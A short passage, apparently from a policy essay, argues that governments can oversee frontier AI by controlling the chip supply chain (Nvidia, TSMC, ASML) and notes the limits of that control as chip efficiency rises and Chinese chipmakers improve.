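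Supporters of national rules add that a government has only a handful of frontier labs to watch and one chip supply chain to control. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines TSMC uses to print them. In November 2026, limits on rented chips were enough to threaten Moonshot's release schedule, despite China's many excellent engineers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip rule and American labs' measures against distillation.

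This control works best at the frontier, where developers need tens of thousands of chips. It depends on continued cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and it will weaken as Huawei and other Chinese companies make better chips. It also can't recover chips that China already has. If efficiency triples each year, then three years from now 1,200 of those chips could do what takes 32,000 today.
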